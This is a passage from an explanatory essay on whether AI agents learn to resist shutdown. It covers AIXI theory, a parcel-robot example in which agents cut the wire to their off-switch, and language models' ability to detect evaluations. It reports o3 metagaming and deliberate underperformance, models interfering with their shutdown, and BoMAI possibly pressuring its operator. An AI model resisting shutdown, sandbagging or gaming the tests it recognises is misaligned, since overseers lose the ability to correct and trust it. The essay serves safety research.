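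Bensinger answered that people predict and avoid death, though no living person has experienced it. Evolved fears are only part of the reason, he said, because people also observe others and generalise to themselves. The commenters are right that an agent with a self-model still needs prior knowledge, but the self-model lets it use much more of what it knows. A robot that regards itself as one robot among many can learn about the beam from a single wrecked machine in the next aisle, while a dualistic robot has to find a pattern linking that wreck to its own commands.

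### Survival as misleading evidence

Of Hutter's papers, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) comes closest to addressing the matter. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop printing at some point, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, where death means that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.98, the estimate is 2 per cent.

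Their Theorem 5 shows that this kind of death has the same effect on an agent's plans as entering a state that gives zero reward for ever. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. This corrects Bensinger's claim that AIXI knows, at least implicitly, that death cannot happen. It does not answer his fallback argument that programs that stop are longer than programs that carry on, and so get little weight.

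Death always scores zero, so whether the agent avoids or seeks it depends on how its designers score everything else. Suppose an agent that knows its world exactly earns 1 for each step with a parcel and 0 for each step without. It never takes an action that is certain to kill it if any other action offers some reward. If the designers subtract 2 from every score, so that the steps earn −1 and −2, the agent will kill itself at the first opportunity, because zero is now the best result available. In a world without death, the subtraction would not change what the agent does.

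An agent that has to learn about its world has a further problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose a guard has a one in ten chance at every step of shutting a robot down for good. The robot begins by giving equal weight to this world and to an otherwise identical one in which the guard never succeeds. Its chance of surviving each step is 0.9 in the risky world and 1 in the safe one. If it survives 20 steps, the odds on the risky world fall to 0.9^20, or about 0.12 to 1, so its belief that the risk is real drops from 50 per cent to about 11, even though the risk at each step is still one in ten.

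Theorem 10 of the paper shows that this happens in general. As AIXI survives, its belief in the risky world can only fall relative to its belief in the safe copy. By Theorem 11, if the world is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step shrinks towards zero along the path it actually takes, however high the true chance is. The theorems describe only agents that survive, and about seven in eight robots with this guard would be gone within 20 steps.

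An informed robot can therefore drift back towards ignorance. At the start, the robot with the guard puts the chance of a press at the next step at 5 per cent, which is half of one in ten. After 20 steps without a press, it puts the chance at about 1 per cent. Suppose a press at the next step would lose 100 parcels, and disabling the switch would mean delivering 3 fewer. Disabling it is worthwhile at the start, when the expected loss from a press is 5 parcels, but not after 20 steps, when it is about 1. The same drift would make the robot careless about beams it had missed by luck.

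The drift stops if the agent avoids the danger. Martin and colleagues describe a world in which the agent can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never collects evidence that jumping is safe, and it may keep believing that the cliff would kill it. Similarly, a robot that cuts the wire to its off switch on its first morning never learns what the intact switch would have done, so nothing it experiences makes the switch look less dangerous.

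### Tampering with the choice itself

Wyeth at first disagreed with Hutter about the anvil. They eventually found they were using slightly different definitions of what AIXI does after someone has tampered with its choices. The usual formula specifies what AIXI would do in any situation its own choices can lead to, but not what it would do after an action it would never have chosen.

One natural way to complete the definition is to have AIXI accept the record of its past actions and plan from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The new player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes. Likewise, if an electrode in AIXI's computer made it choose badly, AIXI would learn nothing about electrodes or computers from its bad choices.

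In Wyeth's version, AIXI ignores the record of its past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. When its body did something else, it treats the difference as an effect of the world. Wyeth proved that when something computable interferes with its choices, this version earns as much reward, on average, as an undisturbed AIXI would in a world whose rules included the interference. He argues that if engineers gently tampered with its computer before releasing it, it would work out that an anvil could interfere permanently, and would avoid anvils. It still could not literally believe that its choices depend on its computer.

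This repair undermines the off-switch. In Orseau and Armstrong's method, the guard overrides the robot's action, and the robot must treat the override as its own choice. Suppose the guard makes the robot stand still after step 5 on half of all days. A robot that accepts the record of standing still as its own choice learns nothing that counts against the guard and still values an intact wire at ten parcels. Wyeth's version works out that it would have chosen to deliver, so it learns that the command to deliver yields no parcel after a press. It then values an intact wire at 7.5 parcels, less than the nine it gets by cutting the wire.

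### What the formal work settles

Wyeth's argument is informal at its most important step, which assumes that AIXI's reasoning about tampering would generalise from gentle interference to destruction. Wyeth and Hutter took up the broader question in 2025 because Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof that a dualistic agent like AIXI fails when it is part of the world. They grant that it is presumably important for a general AI to be aware that it exists within its environment and that the laws of physics therefore govern its computations.

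Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Its programs output the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the same rules have to explain both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter considered a world that returns each action as the reward, 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI does learn the rule, because this world is one of its hypotheses.

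Part of the idea works if the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. It then eventually learns any world in which the past and the latest action completely determine the next percept. Whether this holds for worlds that involve chance is an open problem. The harmful sequences of actions are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary surroundings. None of these theorems is about damage or shutdown, and both Bensinger's prediction and Hutter's remain unproved.

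Other designs let the agent predict itself without this difficulty. Reflective AIXI gives the programs access to an oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, so that agents like AIXI can appear among AIXI's own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, but it starts by treating the two as independent. It would therefore learn about the world from wrecked robots, but nothing about its own future choices.

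Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, have since proposed agents that drop this independence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and it can treat what it learns about similar agents as evidence about itself, which is the kind of inference Bensinger said AIXI could not make. The paper proves that the predictions become accurate if the true universe is among the hypotheses, and it constructs a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes every computable universe. The paper is about cooperation between agents and does not consider off-switches. Its ideal agent, like AIXI, cannot be run.

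### What each answer means for the off-switch

If Bensinger is right, the agent stays ignorant and keeps damaging itself. The owners of such a robot could count on it not to guard its switch for the sake of survival, but they would have to keep it away from beams for as long as they used it. They would also have to worry about the guard's safety, because an agent can threaten people without any idea that it could die. Bensinger expects AIXI, given enough time, to work out that people control its reward and conclude that its best policy is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it.

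If Hutter is right, the robot learns to protect its computer from the beam and, by the same reasoning, from the guard. A decline in self-damage would then be a warning sign that the robot's ignorance was becoming less effective as a safeguard.

The robot might even learn to avoid shutdown before it learns to avoid destruction, because people use an off-switch many times and an anvil falls only once. If the owners restart the robot every morning and give it the previous day's score as its reward, it can learn by trial and error to cut the wire, as the robot that snagged it by accident did, before it has ever met a beam. Owners who wanted to preserve its ignorance could restart it so that the pause did not lower its reward. AIXI counts time in its own steps rather than hours, so it has no reason to avoid a shutdown that removes none of its steps and lowers none of its rewards.

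## What language models learn about themselves

A language model has usually read about off-switches before anyone deploys it, whereas AIXI and the parcel robot would have to learn about theirs from experience or from a notice. The model's training text includes an enormous amount of human writing, such as server manuals, news about AI companies, novels in which computers kill the people who try to turn them off, and research papers on how to prevent this.

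Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot and nobody has told it about the guard's switch. It has still read what guards and switches are for, and an instruction such as "you control this robot" connects those facts to its own situation, so it can represent shutdown. At most, it doesn't know about this particular switch, and it will learn about that switch when it reads the notice.

### Where the knowledge comes from

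Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether people are training it, testing it or using it for real work. A model can acquire this knowledge at several stages.

Language models learn facts about AI during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered a large collection of web text to remove discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the documents. It worked from a list of terms, so it probably caught many documents that mention AI only in passing, but the subject is still not rare.

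After pretraining alone, a language model continues any text in whatever voice the text suggests, so it has no particular identity to which the facts about AI apply. Developers usually change that by putting a system prompt in front of every conversation, a block of text that typically states that the model is an AI assistant and lists the tools it can use. For the model to work as an agent, its instructions may need to include the facts that an unaware system lacks. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers should know which server it is running on so that it doesn't restart that one by mistake.

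Fine-tuning, the further training that turns the network into an assistant, makes the identity more permanent. It can also pass habits from one model to another. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. OLMo 3 learned to imitate answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Of its answers to 6,735 safety-related requests, 21 per cent considered whether the request was a test.

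The remaining source is feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to attend to graders without any text mentioning them, just as a robot can learn to cut the wire by snagging it without being told about the guard.

### Can a model tell that people are testing it?

Since 2024, much of the work measuring situational awareness in language models has focused on one part of it, the ability to tell a test from real use. This ability matters for shutdown because owners usually learn how an agent treats its off-switch by testing the agent.

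Suppose the parcel robot's owners hold a test on some days and cancel the day's score if the robot cuts the wire. If the robot thinks there is a probability q that today is a test, it expects to score 9(1 − q) parcels by cutting the wire and 7.5 by leaving it alone, so it leaves the wire alone whenever q is above 1/6. If one day in four is a test, a robot that can't tell test days from ordinary ones has a q of 1/4 every day and never cuts the wire. A robot that can tell them apart passes every test and cuts the wire on all the other days.

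The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024), an early set of measurements, covered seven components of situational awareness. For one of them, models had to say whether a short excerpt came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues concentrated on that component in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models classify them, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

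The usual score for this task is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model in Needham and colleagues' study scored 0.83 overall, and the highest score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

Li and colleagues updated the method and applied it to 12 models, including some from 2026. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, most of them publicly shared conversations. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or measured the model's performance. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an AUROC of 0.76, and the strongest, Claude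 Opus 4.6, reached 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors. OpenAI's models, for example, went from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

Seemingly minor choices affect these scores. Needham and colleagues picked the questions that worked best for one model, GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this could understate another model's ability by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model separately.

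Which model produced the real conversations also matters. Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts of real use that the same models had produced. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and which model produced a transcript accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings, when it should have accounted for none. A benchmark can therefore partly measure how well models recognise a style of writing. Having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages of each conversation did not remove the effect.

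Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. The task also requires less self-knowledge than the term "situational awareness" suggests. A person who had seen many benchmarks could spot the tests among transcripts of somebody else's conversations. To use the skill as the parcel robot did, a model also has to apply it to the conversation it is in.

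### What a model represents and what it writes

Some models apply what they have learned about themselves and say that they may be in a test. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Li and colleagues cite later, less anecdotal cases. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of runs in its scheming tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training.

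Counting a model's remarks misses whatever it doesn't write down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) instead compared activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They gave six open models 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for each model, then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along it. At the best layer of each model, these scores separated ordinary chat from the questions of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

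The researchers then collected 3,000 answers to honesty-test questions from each model and had another model judge whether the answers showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9 per cent of every model's answers showed no such awareness. The internal score barely helped predict which prompts would lead a model to remark on being tested. In four of the six models, its strongest correlation with the judge's score was no better than a random direction's.

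This finding may mean that the models register that a prompt is a test without saying so, or that the direction partly tracks the style of benchmark questions, which differs from that of ordinary chat in many ways. Heidari and colleagues have some evidence that it isn't only style. When they pushed the activations in the test-like direction as a model wrote, it mentioned testing more often, and the judge's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the OLMo 3 family, the network already separated the two kinds of prompt before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning sharpened the separation. Owners who want to rely on a model's ignorance can't assume it doesn't know something just because it doesn't mention it.

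Experiments on introspection test whether a model has any access to its own internal states, as opposed to facts about AI that it has read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic test, in which researchers add to a model's activations a pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and ask whether it notices an injected "thought". Models sometimes identified the trials with an injection and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in the example given, and some other models did so less often. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model in the prompt that half the trials contain no injection, so a model gains nothing by always saying yes.

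Byrnes defended his self-unaware oracle by claiming that no number of third-person facts adds up to a first-person view. These results bear on that claim, because a model that reports a change in its own activations has some information about itself that it did not read anywhere. The ability is unreliable, though, and the prompt tells the model beforehand that an injection is possible, so the experiments do not show that a model would notice interference that nobody had mentioned. They also do not show whether a model connects such interference with being stopped.

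### How feedback alone can teach it

The most closely documented rise in test awareness happened while OpenAI was training o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. They gave versions of the model from different points in that stretch alignment tests, which check whether a model will lie, cheat or underperform on purpose. The share of samples in which the model remarked that the scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2 per cent at the start of the stretch to 20.6 per cent at the end.

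The training tasks included no alignment tests, so the model did not learn the remark by practising on them. The rate of the remark also stayed at zero on tests of ability. But a broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, became more common on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or monitoring that the scenario does not mention. For example, the model speculated about hidden tests that would run after it submitted its code, and it sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

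One pair of scenarios comes close to a shutdown threat. In the first, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will keep developers from deploying it, and in the second, that a low score will. Reasoning about being tested rose over training only in the first scenario. After safety training and the other steps that produced the released o3, metagaming in that scenario had risen from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of samples, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. The released model's misbehaviour seems to have been at least partly about avoiding restrictions on its abilities or its deployment, and an agent that acts to avoid such restrictions has a concept of its own alteration.

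Safety training reduced metagaming only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in a scenario with an impossible coding task, but from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in the log scenario, where falsification also fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model in the log scenario had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and none of those cases showed that the model knew it was dealing with real users.

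Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that reasoning about feedback is broadly useful for earning reward. If so, enough reinforcement learning would tend to produce it in any sufficiently capable model. Results from the OLMo models give some independent support. OLMo 3.1 is OLMo 3 with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and an earlier study found that it remarked on being tested nearly twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk traced these remarks through training by giving successive versions 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each. At the last pretraining version they sampled, 1.2 per cent of the reasoning contained such a remark. The rate was much higher during fine-tuning on sample answers, fell sharply after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then rose by about half, on average, during reinforcement learning.

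The training data explains the rise during fine-tuning fairly well, since many of the sample answers raised the possibility of a test. It can't explain what happened in reinforcement learning, because the developers did not publish the model's attempts from that stage. The stages may also have different effects in other settings. For example, when Heidari and colleagues gave the larger OLMo 3 model honesty questions, training on pairs of answers did not reduce the remarks.

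### The argument that a model which fails the tests cannot scheme

Scheming means pursuing aims that a model's developers did not intend while hiding this from them. A model that doesn't know when people are watching it would be bad at scheming, so developers can use low scores on tests of situational awareness as evidence of safety. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites an argument by Phuong and colleagues that a model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

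The argument is attractive because nobody has to work out a model's motives if the model can't do what scheming requires. Thornley's remark about MuZero had the same form. Google DeepMind used the argument cautiously in 2025, calling the research behind the tests nascent and setting no pass mark. By April 2026 the argument had become company policy. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level for stealth and situational awareness, and Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model below all of the framework's levels acceptable, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

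Failing a test shows inability only if the model tried and the testers elicited its best performance. To fail on purpose, a model has to recognise the test and see some advantage in failing, so if it and all its predecessors did badly at recognising tests, honest failure is the likelier explanation. A low score on another dangerous ability is weaker evidence of inability once models can tell tests from real use as well as those that Li and colleagues measured, because the model might be holding back. The rise of deliberate underperformance in o3 shows that this can happen, at least when a scenario gives the model a reason for it.

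A model can also fail most of the challenges but occasionally succeed. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Google reported gains for that model over Gemini 3 Pro in its tests of misalignment and AI research. Google judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold, he wrote, but published no details. How much protection inconsistency gives depends on whether anyone notices the failures. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts and nobody notices its failures, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If every failure raises an alarm, it will probably be caught on the first or second try.

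Even with low scores, the argument applies only to severe harm through hidden sabotage, which requires stealth. An agent doesn't need much stealth to delete a script that is about to stop it, and the parcel robot needed only to know that the guard might press a switch and that a wire was within reach. Google's tests could show that a model is unable to run a long deception and still leave open whether it knows about its off-switch.

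Google DeepMind relies on more than a model's inability to cause harm. Once a model reaches the level for machine-learning research and misalignment, the company requires either that safeguards reduce the risk enough or that it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful inclinations. That judgement depends heavily on behavioural tests, which situational awareness undermines. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model had so often remarked on being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

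### Keeping the facts out of the training data

Developers could try to preserve ignorance by removing text about AI before training. The best evidence that filtering can keep a subject out of a model comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. It filtered out text that would teach a model about dangerous viruses and related topics. The simplest filter discarded any document containing enough terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A more selective version, used for part of the data, passed such documents to another model, which kept the harmless ones.

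The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but roughly matched an unfiltered model on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models remained resistant to relearning the material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the best earlier safeguards.

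A model trained on filtered data can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a network to disrupt its own processing of harmful material, reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model on the missing text and then supplied the abstract with each question.

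This weakness is more serious for a model's knowledge of itself than for its knowledge of biology. Conveying an expert's understanding of viruses takes a great deal of text that is expensive to collect, which is partly why the filter held up so well, but one sentence is enough to convey that people can switch off a program. Someone has to deliberately give a model the missing biology, while an agent's owners supply facts about its situation in the normal course of work, through the system prompt, the files it reads and the web pages it visits. The encyclopedia articles that left the biology models ignorant also contained little about the missing subject, whereas the conversations used to turn a network into an assistant repeatedly refer to it as one.

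The model may also work out what the filter removed. The filtered biology models evidently could not derive specialist virology from general biology, but inferring that it can be shut down would take a model far fewer steps. If it knows that programs run on computers and that people turn computers off, it needs only to learn that it is a program. Hudson and Treutlein had the same worry about their oracles.

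Tice and colleagues ran the closest experiment to filtering out a model's knowledge of itself, although they were studying the effect on behaviour. They trained several models of the same size as O'Brien's. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and others on ordinary text with about one per cent of invented documents added. These documents described AI systems in difficult situations, behaving well in one version and badly in the other. Each model then answered thousands of questions that cast it as an AI with two choices, the worse of which brought some advantage, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

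On the 2,671 questions that had matching invented documents, and on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written none, the models picked the worse option this often:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

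Removing discussion of AI from the training data helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The good examples kept their advantage after the models were all fine-tuned into assistants in the same way. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the worse option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

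The experiment is limited because the models were small, each question offered only two written options, and choosing an option is easier than carrying it out. A model that guessed would pick the worse option half the time, so the 45 per cent for the ordinary model may reflect poor understanding as well as bad inclinations. The filter also left basic knowledge of AI in place, and each question told the model what was about to happen to it, so the filtered model was aware of shutdown when it answered. It had only read less about how an AI might respond, and it still chose the worse option in nearly a third of the questions with matching documents.

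Tice and colleagues point out that many of their good examples showed an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, which the filtered model had hardly ever seen. On this evidence, a developer who wants a model to leave its off-switch alone would do better to tell it about the switch, with examples of good conduct, than to hide it. They think filtering could be worthwhile for narrower material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Filtering such material is more realistic because a model is less likely to work out the details of a particular monitor than the existence of off-switches.

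### From knowing to acting

A model that knows people can shut it down meets only the first of the four conditions in the argument that a model would resist shutdown. The argument also requires that the model have something to lose, be able to prevent the shutdown, and care about what comes later. The stories that Tice and colleagues added did not hide shutdown from the model, but they still changed which option it chose.

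In one scenario, o3 had to repeat its private answers for a safety board. It reasoned increasingly about oversight during reinforcement learning, but its rate of dishonest answers ended close to where it had started. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that reasoning about graders became more common from one version of o3 to the next, but that the versions rarely recognised a question as a test of their preferences and then chose against the option the grader was said to favour. The newer GPT-5.5 did this markedly more often, though only when the user's message stated what the grader favoured, and it reasoned about graders no more than the late version of o3 did.

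According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, recognising a simulated scenario as a test usually made Gemini models act more safely, but sometimes led them to misbehave. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when a more aggressive automated tester ran them. Behaviour also varies with what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that, on a set of requests that probe a model's safeguards, the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that someone was testing its abilities than when it wrote that someone was testing its limits.

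A shutdown test can understate or overstate how often a model would interfere with its off-switch. A model that suspects it is being tested might leave the switch alone because it expects a grader to disapprove of tampering, or disable it because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, so models that know about the switch do sometimes act on that knowledge. How often they would do so outside a test depends partly on whether their training has given them any stake in what happens after shutdown.

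## Whether short-horizon training keeps an agent indifferent to its future

A myopic agent may know when it will be shut down and still gain nothing by preventing the shutdown, because the reward it would lose falls beyond its horizon. Situational awareness therefore does not weaken this protection, as it can weaken protection that relies on ignorance. The protection depends on where the horizon ends and on whether training actually produces an agent with one.

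### Where the horizon has to end

Suppose the parcel robot is informed but counts only the parcels of the first H steps of the day. If it cuts the wire first, it expects H − 1 parcels. If it leaves the wire alone and H is at least 5, it expects 5 + 0.5(H − 5). Cutting is therefore better only if H is more than 7. A robot that counts six steps compares five parcels with 5.5 and leaves the wire alone, while one that counts eight compares seven with 6.5 and cuts it. In general, the robot disables the switch if its horizon is longer than k + c/p steps, so the longest safe horizon is shorter when the switch is more likely to be pressed or the wire is quicker to cut.

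This protection fails if the horizon moves forward with the robot. Suppose that at every step the robot counts the present step and the next three. Its comparison changes as the guard's coin toss gets closer:

| Step | Steps it counts | Parcels if it cuts the wire | Parcels if it leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 to 7 | 3 | 3 |
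| 5 | 5 to 8 | 3 | 2.5 |

The robot cuts the wire by step 5, but anyone who watched only the first three steps would have thought it was indifferent to the switch.

Discounting, the usual way to make an agent care less about later reward, has the same flaw. The robot gives up one parcel if it cuts the wire. If each step counts for three quarters as much as the one before, the robot values its expected loss from the press at about 0.36 of a parcel at step 1, so it leaves the wire alone. At step 5 it values the same loss at about 1.14 parcels, so it cuts the wire.

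The horizon therefore has to end at a fixed point no later than the press. If the owners score steps 1 to 5 as one episode and steps 6 to 10 as another, cutting the wire during the first episode would leave the robot with four parcels instead of five, so it never cuts the wire. If the first episode ends after step 4 instead, the second runs from step 5 to step 10. At step 5 the robot expects five parcels if it cuts the wire and 3.5 if it doesn't, so it cuts the wire. The owners have to know in advance when they will want to use the switch, which is hard to predict for emergencies.

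### An agent in a sealed room

Another way to fix the boundary is to build it into the agent's surroundings. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), a variant of AIXI that shares a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a set number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step, before the door opens.

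BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over and its rewards are settled, so nothing it causes outside can raise that reward. This argument does not depend on the agent being ignorant. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it.

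They prove one result about ability and one about safety. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and this is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from the mentor. The ability result is that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero. This assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing. To meet that assumption, the agent has to consider so many hypotheses that nobody could run it.

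Safety is harder to prove because the agent has to learn that outside events don't affect its reward. The computer stores each reward in its memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. The agent might come to believe that its real reward is whatever the memory ends up holding, and try to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the memory later. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does.

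The design gives such beliefs a lower initial weight. Each hypothesis is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed amount during them, and each extra cell of that fixed memory multiplies the program's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. A program that tracks outside events during an episode should need extra cells. If it needs three more and β is 0.1, it starts with a thousandth of the weight of an otherwise equal program, and evidence that fits both equally well will not change that ratio.

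Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which the episode's rewards depend on the outside effects of the agent's actions uses more memory than a true model.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the work, compares ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard, using the smallest neural network that beat the median entry on each. Networks for bigger tasks were mostly wider, from 8 units for a pendulum described by three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But the network for an easier version of the same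 robot task, also described by 24 variables, had only 400. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter, and they had not yet tested the case their proof depends on, adding an outside world to a model of a room.

The theorem also does not establish how long the agent takes to become harmless. Cohen and colleagues argue that mentors could teach it early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this argument is hand-waving.

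The design gives the agent no reason to resist being switched off between episodes, but an interruption during an episode still reduces its reward. If ten steps remain and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 at each, it expects to lose eight points if the operator opens the door early. It can only print text, but it has a reason to print whatever will keep the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power inside the room, and they consider that it might demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside. They answer that the agent could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

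### Short-sighted learners that invested in their future

BoMAI is short-sighted by definition, because its objective counts only the reward from one episode. Real agents are trained, and training that looks short-sighted may not produce a short-sighted agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration of this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, and they looked for changes to the training that would make the learner act on it.

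In one test, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating now but lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The learners were trained to maximize only the present reward, so they should have defected every time. Cooperating is like cutting the wire to an off switch, since it gives up something now for a later gain that the learner is not supposed to count.

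Learners trained by plain trial and error almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learning program's settings. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, many learners ended up cooperating. Each still learned only from its present reward, but the copying favoured those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. This happened even when the copying took place after every step, probably because a learner cooperating now had usually cooperated on the previous step too.

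The owners of a fleet of parcel robots could make the same mistake. Suppose each robot learns only from the parcel it delivers at the present step, and every week the owners copy the programs of the highest scorers into the rest of the fleet. A robot that happens to cut the wire every morning delivers nine parcels a day, while the others average 7.5. After enough weeks most of the fleet will cut the wire, although no robot was rewarded for cutting it during its own learning.

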